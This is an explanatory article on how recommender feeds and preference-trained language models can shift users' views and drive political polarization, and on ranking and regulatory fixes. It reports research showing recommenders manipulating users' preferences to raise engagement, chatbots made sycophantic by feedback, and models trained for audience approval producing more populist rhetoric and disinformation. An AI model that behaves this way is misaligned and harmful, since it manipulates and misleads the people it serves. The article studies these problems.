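After ten weeks of the partisan feed, she is a partisan. Her initial and final preferences each strongly favour the feed that produces them. Under her initial preferences, ten weeks of the partisan feed total −10 and ten weeks of the mixed feed total 20. Under her final preferences, the totals are 30 for the partisan feed and −10 for the mixed feed.

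Scoring each week by the preferences she has at the time doesn't give a fair comparison either. The partisan feed scores −1 in the first week and 3 in each of the other nine, for a total of 26 against 20. Recommenders that maximize long-term clicks use essentially this measure, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. In this example, the partisan feed scores higher over any period longer than four weeks.

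Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible notions of alignment, each a rule for what a system should maximize. The next table applies them to the same woman, assuming she would have had the mixed feed without the system.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Feed it selects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers in each week | Partisan | Rewards making her easier to please |
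| Final reward | Hers at the end | Partisan | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Mixed | Can lock in her first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Hers in each week if the system did not exist | Mixed | Gives no credit for helping her improve on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers in each week, but the system must not alter how her preferences develop | Mixed | Rules out beneficial influence |
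| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Mixed | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have | Mixed | May allow nothing except inaction |

The last notion, Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the most cautious. It accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences, and it rules out any policy that another acceptable one could improve on. Here even one week of the partisan feed would be worse for the moderate, so only the mixed feed qualifies.

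Serving someone's initial preferences to protect them from manipulation can go wrong in two ways. First, if the woman had started as a partisan, the system would keep her on the partisan feed, and if something else made her more moderate, it would push her back. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition changes his preferences and leaves him miserable.

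The scores also don't measure whether a change is legitimate. Suppose the woman had ignored politics until her feed introduced her to a civil rights campaign, which she now supports passionately. Her two sets of preferences could have the same scores as before, yet many people would approve of the change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is optimal when preferences change. But they are cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

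### No baseline is neutral

Several of these proposals compare a system with what would have happened without it, so their results can depend on that alternative. Suppose the woman's preferences and the two feeds are the same as before, but without the system she would have watched a partisan television channel that affected her as the partisan feed does. ParetoUD would now accept only the partisan feed, because even one week of the mixed feed would be worse for her as a partisan. Constrained real-time reward would also select the partisan feed, and natural shifts reward would do so from the second week on.

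The baselines available to a real platform have similar problems. A long-standing user's "initial" preferences may result from years of earlier recommendations. A chronological feed depends on whom the user follows, which X's ranking seems to have influenced. A random selection reflects what people have posted, including attacks that parties wrote because the ranking rewarded them. In the 2022 simulation, random recommendations also shifted users' preferences, moving them towards the region opposite the one the long-horizon recommender favoured.

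Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that no system that structures people's interactions can be neutral. They consider ParetoUD too conservative because it would often recommend inaction. They want designers to govern influence instead of trying to avoid it, and propose that systems improve people's well-being within certain limits. For example, a system should not set people's short-term wants against their longer-term values, and people should still endorse the outcome in hindsight.

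The woman in the example would pass the second test, since she ends up as a partisan who approves of her partisan feed. Kanwal and Tran also propose limiting how far a system moves people from a baseline, which they say should depend on culture and stage of development. Somebody would still have to choose that baseline. A platform could at least report its results against several baselines, as Carroll and colleagues did with two in their simulation. Outsiders could then see whether a feed looks harmless only against the baseline its owner picked.

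## Can feedback from partisan users pull language models apart?

Developers also train language models on people's preferences, so a chatbot with a partisan audience might drift towards that audience's views. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model that can already follow instructions writes several answers to each prompt. People rank the answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then adjust the language model so its answers get high scores from the reward model. Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so the finished model tends to agree with its users.

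A feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, and it can choose different ones for each user. A language model writes the content itself, and one model may serve all groups. Its training has to combine preferences that conflict, so the result depends on who gave the feedback. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2, where r₁ and r₂ are the scores the reward model gives them:

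P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Suppose Democrats always prefer one answer to a question about gun control and Republicans always prefer the other. If raters are split evenly between the parties, the best-fitting reward model gives the answers equal scores. If 90 percent are Democrats, it scores the Democrats' answer about 2.2 points higher, because Democrats outnumber Republicans 9 to 1 and e^2.2 is about 9.

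Existing reward models already favour some groups' opinions. Elle had seven open reward models score the possible answers to survey questions, then compared their opinions with those of 60 demographic groups. Overall agreement with people varied between models, but the order of the groups was fairly consistent, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.83 for political parties. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and relatively poorly matched people with more extreme ideologies. Prompting a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group hardly improved its match with that group.

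Reward models that rank groups alike would push language models in similar directions. However, three of the seven reward models came from the same project, Elle did not train any language models with them, and most of the data date from 2024.

### Do partisans choose different models?

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) propose a loop they call the centrifugal alignment spiral. It occurs only if people's politics influence which model they choose, feedback from a model's users shifts its answers, and that shift influences which model people choose later.

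The evidence on which AI systems partisans choose comes from an experiment that several of the same researchers reported separately. In it, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose a system in a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 in the paid one.

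Overall, 71 percent of participants returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. The published figures imply repeat rates of about 77 percent among participants who saw the models' names and 65 percent among those who saw neutral labels, so brand loyalty can explain only part of the pattern. Participants may also have returned to a model because they thought it was better.

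Outside the experiment, most chatbot users still share a model. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44 percent of American adults use ChatGPT, 8 percent use Grok and 6 percent use Claude. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49 percent use any chatbot, with almost no difference between the parties. Roughly nine in ten chatbot users therefore use ChatGPT at least sometimes, so its audience can't lean very heavily toward one party.

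### Training copies of a model on opposite audiences

To test whether feedback shifts a model, Törnberg and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on feedback from a different synthetic audience. One audience was 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other was the reverse. The base model wrote eight answers to each of 500 survey questions on which the parties differed widely. For each question, 50 synthetic users preferred the answer most popular with their party in Pew's surveys and rejected the least popular one. The researchers trained the copies on these pairs without a reward model.

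They then gave both copies 160 new questions with large partisan gaps and counted how often their answers differed. The main results are averages over five runs. The researchers also tried lighter training, with one pass through the data instead of two and smaller adjustments at each step.

| Model | Different answers after main training (percent) | Different answers after lighter training (percent) |
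|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6 | Not tested |

The amount of divergence depended heavily on training intensity. Some of it was probably chance, and the team didn't train pairs of copies on the same audience to measure how much. The direction is more convincing, because in every run with every model, the copy with the Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

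The political gap between the copies was smaller than the table might suggest. If 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans favour an answer, that answer has a margin of 0.4. Calculations elsewhere in the paper imply that the copies' average margins differed by only about 0.02 to 0.05 after the main training. The copies gave the same answer to most questions, and when they disagreed, the copy with the more Democratic audience sometimes gave the answer more popular with Republicans.

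Törnberg and colleagues also tested whether the effect spread to topics on which the copies had received no feedback. They left out all questions about one area, such as foreign policy or economic policy, trained the copies on the rest, and tested them on the omitted area. The Qwen copies still differed on 34 to 40 percent of questions, depending on the prompt format, and kept at least two thirds of their political gap. For Mistral, a consistent political gap appeared mainly on economic policy and welfare. For GPT-OSS, the direction of the gap varied with the topic and the prompt. Some of these tests were small, and the one on foreign policy had only eight questions.

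The researchers describe the training as a stress test. Every synthetic Republican had the same preferences, although real Republicans disagree with each other. The audiences were also more lopsided than the choice experiment would suggest. If two equally popular models competed for equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a gap of 19.9 points would give each model an audience split about 60 to 40.

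Real feedback would also include far less politics. Only 13 percent of the adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues get news from chatbots. Americans who discuss politics with Claude mostly look for information, not recommendations, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. Someone's rating of a factual answer may reveal less about their party than their reply to an opinion survey.

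### Pooling the feedback

If feedback from separate audiences makes models diverge, mixing that feedback should prevent this. Törnberg and colleagues tested the idea on copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, by replacing part of each copy's partisan audience with synthetic users drawn from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population (percent) | Questions the copies answered differently (percent) |
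|---|---|
| 0 | 31.9 |
| 25 | 21.3 |
| 50 | 16.9 |
| 75 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 3.8 |

The team ran each condition only once, so it is hard to know how much the results would vary between runs. A related experiment used the same model with fully separate audiences and increased the number of synthetic users per question from 10 to 20 to 50. Divergence rose from 20.6 to 26.9 to 32.9 percent. The 20-user condition appears to match the first row of the table except for the random seed, yet the two results differ by 5 points. Chance could therefore account for much of the rise between 20 and 50 users, but probably not for the fall from 31.9 to 3.8 percent. It is unknown whether pooling works as well on a large commercial model.

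A company can easily pool feedback from its own users. But if Democrats and Republicans use models from different companies, those competitors would have to coordinate, perhaps by sharing a reference dataset. Somebody would also have to decide whose feedback to include and how much weight to give each group. Pooling makes models more alike, but their shared answers could still favour whichever group supplies the most feedback.

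### When would the loop feed itself?

The researchers connected choice and feedback in a simulation. In it, 5,000 users have fixed political positions between −1 (left) and 1 (right) and repeatedly choose among four models that start near the centre. A user at position x values a model at position z at −α|x − z|, and is more likely to choose a model she values more. A larger α means that politics matters more to her choice. After each round, a model moves to

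z_new = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here f is the average feedback from the model's users, η is how strongly the model responds to it, and λ is the strength of the pull back towards the centre.

A simplified version of the loop has two models, at −0.05 and 0.05, and users at −0.4 and 0.4. It uses the settings from the main simulation, where α is 4, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. At first, 60 percent of the users on the right and 40 percent of those on the left choose the model at 0.05. The average position of that model's users is 0.079, which is further right than the model, so the model moves to 0.051. Its next audience is slightly more one-sided, and the two models keep separating until they reach about −0.26 and 0.26.

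If α is 2, only 55 percent of the users on the right choose that model. Its audience averages 0.04, so the model moves back to 0.049, and the two models slowly converge. Feedback moves a model further from the centre only if its audience is further out than the model is, by enough to overcome the pull back.

In the full simulation with α at 4, small differences between the models grew, and the models almost always kept their original left-to-right order. Shuffling the feedback among the models, or giving them all the same pooled feedback, largely eliminated the divergence. The divergence was stronger when users tended to return to the same model.

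The choice experiment didn't measure how politically different people thought the models were, so it is compatible with values of α from about 1 to 4. The main setting is at the top of that range. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that plausible settings fall on both sides of the point where differences start to grow. The simulation also leaves out price and quality, which may matter more than politics when people choose a chatbot.

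The models in this simulation move apart because their users sort themselves, even though no user's preferences change. This loop depends on people noticing the new differences between models and acting on them, which nobody has tested directly. The researchers suggest a blind test in which people choose between the two trained copies.

In a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). They saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, Republicans became modestly more interested in using them. A change in a model's politics can therefore affect how much people say they want to use it. But the result also gives companies a reason to make their models more neutral, since doing so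 might win over Republicans without losing many Democrats.

### Models that compete for votes and attention

A model could also learn divisive rhetoric from an audience that nobody has sorted by party. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, played 20 people with different life stories, each of whom chose between two versions of every message. El and Zou then trained the models on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

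Each gain in the table is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The other columns show the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Model and method | Vote gain | Populist rhetoric | Election disinformation | Engagement gain | Social media disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 2.4 | 26.7 → 30.0 | 5.7 → 7.0 | 5.4 | 1.7 → 4.0 |
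| Qwen, choices and comments | 3.0 | 26.7 → 29.9 | 5.7 → 7.2 | 7.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 |
| Llama, choices only | 4.2 | 23.0 → 24.5 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 2.8 | 7.8 → 6.6 |
| Llama, choices and comments | 4.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 2.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution. Both trained versions instead said the candidate opposed "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The praise had become an attack on an out-group, though neither the instructions nor the training method specified one.

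The abstract combines results from two models. The 4.9 percent gain in votes is Llama's, while the 12.5 percent increase in populist rhetoric and the 22.3 percent increase in disinformation are Qwen's, from a method that gained Qwen only 2.4 points. The largest figure, a 188.6 percent rise in social media disinformation, is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. Llama's disinformation on social media fell while its engagement rose.

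El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had demographic profiles instead of life stories. Populist rhetoric again rose in all four cases, by 14 to 25 percent. Election disinformation did not change on average, so the populism result is more robust.

These experiments can't show how voters would react. GPT-4o-mini may simply favor messages written in a style similar to its own, and real voters can look up a claim and punish a candidate for making it up. Language models also vary in how well they imitate group loyalty. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared how accurate people and models rated headlines that suited their own political side or the other side. The gap between ratings for the two kinds of headline was 86 percent as large for GPT 5.2 as for people, but only 36 percent as large for another model.

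The only test with human judges involved product descriptions. People preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, close to what the simulation had predicted. But choosing between product descriptions doesn't involve hostility toward a rival party, and the test didn't measure whether people would reward false claims. The simulated people also kept the same personalities throughout, so the results don't show whether populist messages would make an audience more populist.

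If the populism result holds for real voters, pooling feedback would not be enough to prevent it. Pooling stops models from learning different things from different audiences, but feedback from a mixed audience can still train every model to attack somebody.

### Evidence from deployed assistants

Deployed models already differ in their politics. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American midterm races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent. The researchers used the developer interface, and OpenAI objected that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

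That test doesn't show that users' feedback caused the difference. Developers also write rules for political answers, choose the training data and add hidden instructions, and Timoneda points out that outsiders usually can't tell which of these produced a given behaviour. Timoneda's audit found that Grok 4.3 leaned further right than Grok 3. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. A more conservative audience or a decision by the company could have caused these changes.

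The clearest case of feedback changing a deployed model is an OpenAI update that made its model too eager to please everyone, without favouring a party. OpenAI withdrew the update and said it would rely less on short-term feedback, according to Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. To find out whether partisan feedback has a separate effect, a company could train copies of its model on ratings from users in strongly Democratic and strongly Republican areas, then compare the copies' answers. No developer seems to have published such a comparison.

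One model can also serve users from both parties by telling them different things. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 Americans who asked ChatGPT about the midterms with its memory of earlier chats on and off. With memory on, answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, mostly through what they emphasized. Such tailoring might give people less reason to switch models, but Democrats and Republicans would still get different answers.

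## Which changes to ranking and training reduce polarization, and at what cost?

A platform could interrupt the feedback loop at four points. It could learn from something other than quick reactions, rank posts by something other than predicted engagement, let users choose a different feed, or change how each new model learns from the results of the last one. Researchers have mostly tested new rankings, because they can reorder a feed with a browser extension, while only the platform can retrain its model.

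### Asking people what they think of posts

If hasty clicks are a poor guide to what people value, a platform could ask them directly. Milli and colleagues' feed based on such answers contained less anger than Twitter's but about as many attacks on the reader's out-group. People can sincerely prefer posts that flatter their own side, and asking them what they value won't change that preference.

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) compared what people thought of a feed with how it changed their beliefs. First, 497 Americans upvoted, downvoted or skipped 72 short posts on six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Then 995 other people rated their belief on each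 topic from 0 to 100, saw three posts about it, and rated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five methods of choosing the posts. One method, personalized engagement, showed liberals the posts that other liberals had upvoted most, and showed conservatives the posts that other conservatives had upvoted most.

People with personalized feeds found the posts more insightful, and gave them more upvotes and fewer downvotes, than people with any other feed. They also ended up with the least agreement and the least accurate beliefs. Training a model on answers to "was this insightful?" might therefore produce much the same feed as counting likes. These results come from a 2024 conference paper. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) reports that a later version, which appeared in 2026 at CHI,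 a conference on human-computer interaction, reached the same main conclusions.

### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on both sides value. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans see two posts about immigration. The table shows the percentage who approve of each.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 90 | 20 | 55 | 20 |
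| Post B | 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 45 |

Ranking by average approval puts post A first, while ranking by the lower figure puts post B first. If 80 percent of the audience were Democrats, average approval would rise to 76 percent for post A and 49 percent for post B, so post A's lead would grow. The lower figures would stay the same because they don't depend on group size.

The exact ranking rule matters a lot. Burton and colleagues tested a version that chose the posts with the most even ratio of conservative to liberal upvotes. Under this rule, a post with 20 upvotes from each side ranks above a post with 150 from one side and 120 from the other, so it can favour posts that neither side likes much.

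This may help explain their mixed results on the three matters of opinion. To compare two rankings, the researchers repeatedly drew a group of 100 people from each and checked which group's beliefs had moved closer together. Bridging did better than personalized engagement 65 percent of the time, but better than random posts only 35 percent of the time. It also usually did worse than a ranking that showed everyone the posts with the most votes of either kind.

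Burton and colleagues point out that agreement isn't always desirable. People gain nothing by agreeing on the wrong answer to a factual question, such as whether the sea will rise by more than 0.3 metres by 2100. For such questions they tested "intelligence-based ranking", which showed people posts that the other side had upvoted and their own side had passed over. On the three predictions, it improved the accuracy of a group's average belief more than random posts did 67 percent of the time, more than personalized engagement did 60 percent of the time, and more than ranking by total votes did only 17 percent of the time. The experiment can't establish which ranking is best in general, because it covered three topics of each kind and the results varied widely between them.

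### How Community Notes finds agreement

X uses a bridging algorithm in Community Notes, a program in which volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe how it replaced a majority rule in February 2022. Under the old rule, a note counted as helpful if at least 84 percent of its raters said so. The new algorithm instead fits a model to all the ratings, in which each rating is roughly

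rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how lenient the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that the algorithm infers from who tends to agree with whom, without needing labels for who is on the left or right. A note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40.

Suppose that 100 equally lenient people rate two notes, that 90 of them have a position of −1 and 10 have a position of +1, and that μ is 0.2. All 90 people on the first side find note A helpful, but none of the other 10 do. With 90 percent approval, it passes the majority rule. The model attributes the split to the note's position (f_n = −0.5), which leaves a helpfulness of only 0.3, so note A fails. Note B gets approval from 72 of the 90 and 8 of the 10. At 80 percent it fails the majority rule, but both sides like it equally,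 so its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.6. It passes. (The real system also shrinks its estimates towards zero, which this example ignores.)

Requiring agreement means that many notes never appear. Bertani and colleagues cite earlier research finding that only about 13 percent of posts with at least one note display one, and that displayed notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post. Reposts have a half-life of about 6 hours. If that rate holds, about 95 percent of reposting is over by the time a note appears at 26 hours. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes the algorithm labels helpful has also been falling since May 2024. Agreement may be hardest to reach on the most divisive posts, so this method could leave the posts that matter most for polarization without notes.

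### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested on Facebook, Reddit and X whether five new rankings could reduce hostility between parties. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election, and covered 9,386 adults who installed a browser extension. The extension left the platforms' own rankings in place for 2,729 of them. For the rest, it sent the first posts on each page to the researchers' server, which changed the selection or order. The server added the same delay for everyone, so slow loading shouldn't explain any differences between the groups.

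Two of the rankings only reordered posts and comments, using text classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. "Uprank Bridging" moved up posts that scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity, respect and careful reasoning. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also moved down posts containing insults, threats, stereotypes or moral outrage.

The other three rankings, which the researchers chose through a competition, brought in new posts:

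- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that contradict partisan stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
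- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, up to 15 percent of the feed.

The table shows each ranking's effects compared with the control group. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the others in minutes of use a day. An asterisk marks effects that are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | Reported experiences | Facebook | Reddit | X |
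|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

With all five rankings combined, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.003 to 0.051), which is significant at the 5 percent level. The index includes the gap between people's ratings of the two parties and how comfortable they are having friends from each. The ratings gap averaged about 40 degrees and fell by about 1.5, a change significant only at the 10 percent level on its own. People seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly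 cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant by itself.

The rankings had no significant overall effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about how much the other side supports violence. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but people reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations), based on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this effect. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that news can be upsetting and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued.

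Add News had one of the largest effects on polarization and the worst effect on users' reported experience. A platform that chose among the five rankings by user satisfaction would probably reject it.

Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to strict bridging-based ranking, had the smallest estimated effect. But its confidence interval runs from about −0.046 to +0.024, so it may have worked as well as the best of the other rankings. It also relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would like, which the team did not systematically check against real Democrats and Republicans.

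### Who took part, and who stayed

About 62 percent of the sample identified with or leaned towards the Democrats. This probably didn't affect the main result much, because the estimated fall in polarization was similar for Democrats (0.026) and everyone else (0.032).

Attrition is a bigger concern. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week and met the other conditions for inclusion, and 3,739 completed the final survey in January 2025. Response rates to the later surveys were similar across groups, and whether or not their feeds had changed, people with similar backgrounds were about equally likely to respond. This makes a biased comparison less likely, but people who enjoyed the new feeds may still have stayed while those who disliked them left. The people who stayed may also differ from the average user in their patience with extensions and surveys.

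The extension worked only in Chrome on a computer, and participants had to do at least 30 percent of their social media use there. They still saw the usual feeds on their phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Exposure on X was especially low. Before the new rankings started, half of the participants with usage data for X spent less than 15 seconds a day on it in the browser. By the final survey, people had used the new rankings for about three to four months of the six-month study.

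### Is the effect too small to matter?

A fall of 1.5 degrees would be too small to notice in any one person. The 2020 Facebook experiments could not distinguish an effect of about that size from zero, so the two sets of results may disagree less than the headlines suggested. After a strict correction for testing ten outcomes, the fall in polarization would no longer be statistically significant, but the result for worse experiences would be.

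Stray and colleagues reply that the gap between the parties' ratings has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a 1.5-degree reduction undoes about two and a half years of growth. Other methods reduce partisan hostility by an average of 5.4 degrees, but most are single sessions that researchers would have to repeat with each person. A platform could apply a new ranking to everybody and leave it on.

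They also expect larger effects if platforms adopted such rankings, for three reasons. The rankings would reach people's phones. Users who became less hostile would share less hostile material with their friends. Politicians and journalists would have less reason to write attacks if attacks no longer spread. The third reason has some support, because political parties told Facebook they had adapted to its 2018 ranking change.

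None of the three guarantees a larger effect, though. Once a platform rewards posts that sound compassionate, people who want attention will learn to write them, and a classifier trained on ordinary posts may fail to distinguish these from sincere ones. Applying a ranking to every hour of use might also bring diminishing returns. A trial in a few whole cities or countries would show more than another experiment on scattered individuals, because people's friends and local politicians would be using the new ranking too.

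### Adding variety to the feed

Another approach is to show people a wider range of views instead of favouring agreement. ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* reports a series of experiments in which repeatedly seeing a view online moved people's beliefs towards it. The researchers argue that adding some random recommendations can help without removing personalization. But random content can either moderate users or drive them apart, depending on how they react to views they dislike, as the opposite predictions of De Pasquale and colleagues and Lin and colleagues showed.

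*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models users whose opinions respond to friends, recommended creators and their own starting views, while creators adapt to their audiences. The recommender takes account of people up to d links away in each user's social network. When d is small, users get content close to their own opinions, and opinions gather into more separate clusters. Increasing d reduces the number of clusters but lowers satisfaction. The drop in satisfaction is partly a matter of definition, because the model measures satisfaction by how closely content matches a user's opinion and so leaves out people who enjoy content they disagree with.

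Add News and Challenging Stereotypes tested variety on real people. Both made reported experiences worse, as the model would predict, but only Add News significantly reduced polarization. It took a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones, then matched them to each user's interests. An earlier experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy, in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other side, reduced polarization by a similar amount (0.03 standard deviations). Well-sourced news may therefore be a safer kind of variety than a random selection of posts, which would include many insults from the other side.

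### Could classifiers bury legitimate anger?

People are often angry for good reasons, but Jigsaw's classifier for moral outrage can't distinguish justified outrage from unjustified outrage. It detects anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards, which would describe many posts about police brutality or wage theft. In tests on online comments, it scored a randomly chosen outraged comment higher than a calm one about 93 percent of the time.

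How far this lowers such posts in the ranking depends on the weights. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic scores each post as the average of six good qualities, minus half the average of a group of manipulative qualities, minus half the average of four toxic ones. Moral outrage lowers the score with a weight of 1/18, while a personal story raises it with a weight of 1/6.

Suppose a nurse writes about patients who suffered because her ward had too few staff. Her post scores 0.9 for personal story, 0.6 each for compassion and reasoning, and 0.1 for each of the other three good qualities. The six scores average 0.4, and an outrage score of 0.9 subtracts 0.05, leaving 0.35. Her post ranks above a cheerful one about a football team, which gets 0.25 from scores of 0.9 for shared interests, 0.6 for respect and 0 for everything else. If she had instead written one furious sentence calling the managers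 murderers, her post would drop far down the feed, because it would have few good qualities to offset its scores for outrage, insult and toxicity. An angry post can therefore rank well if it explains the anger, which favours people with the time and skill to write an explanation.

Classifiers also make cruder mistakes. Stray and colleagues removed a nuance classifier because it mostly measured comment length, and a profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive posts. A platform would need to keep checking for such errors, particularly in dialects and languages that were rare in the training data.

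A related weakness of cross-group approval is that it can hide a minority's complaints until the majority agrees with them. If 95 percent of a minority and 20 percent of everyone else approve of a post about discrimination, a ranking by the lower figure scores it at 20, well below a bland post that half of each group likes. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it. Hiding these complaints would not meet that aim, even if it lowered every polarization score. Platforms could reduce the risk by applying cross-group approval to only part of the feed.

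### What would platforms lose?

The effect of the new rankings on use varied by platform. With Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, people spent about 7 percent less time on Facebook and 12 percent less on Reddit, but 16 percent more on X. Diverse Approval cut time on X by about 17 percent and left the other two platforms nearly unchanged. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms may not have found the best balance between their business and society, and that some could improve both.

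Their summary figures for all five rankings together are −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X. These are almost identical to a separate estimate for the two reordering rankings alone, so they may describe only those two. A simple average of the five rows in the table gives smaller changes of −0.29, −0.12 and +0.13.

Even the favourable results give each company a different incentive. X might gain users' time by adopting "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", but Facebook's owner would lose some. The figures also don't include advertising income, and they cover only computers. People who spent less time on Facebook on their computers may have made up for it on their phones.

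Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of Burton's co-authors, says an algorithm that could improve discussions has little value if it makes users leave, but that polarization is too serious to ignore. The team suggests that regulation may be necessary, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*. A rule for all large platforms would also limit one drawback for a platform of acting alone. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts on three platforms, people spent more time on other sites.

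### Letting users choose

A platform can let people choose their own ranking. Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system that is "not based on profiling" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that Article 27 requires platforms to give users control over their recommendations, and that Article 25 prohibits manipulative designs.

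Fabbri describes how Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court in September 2025 because Facebook and Instagram made their feed without profiling hard to find and returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened the app. In October, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to remember each user's choice. Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026, lost its appeal in March, and then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

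EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, complained that YouTube makes its feed without profiling difficult to access. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found that access to such feeds was limited on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat.

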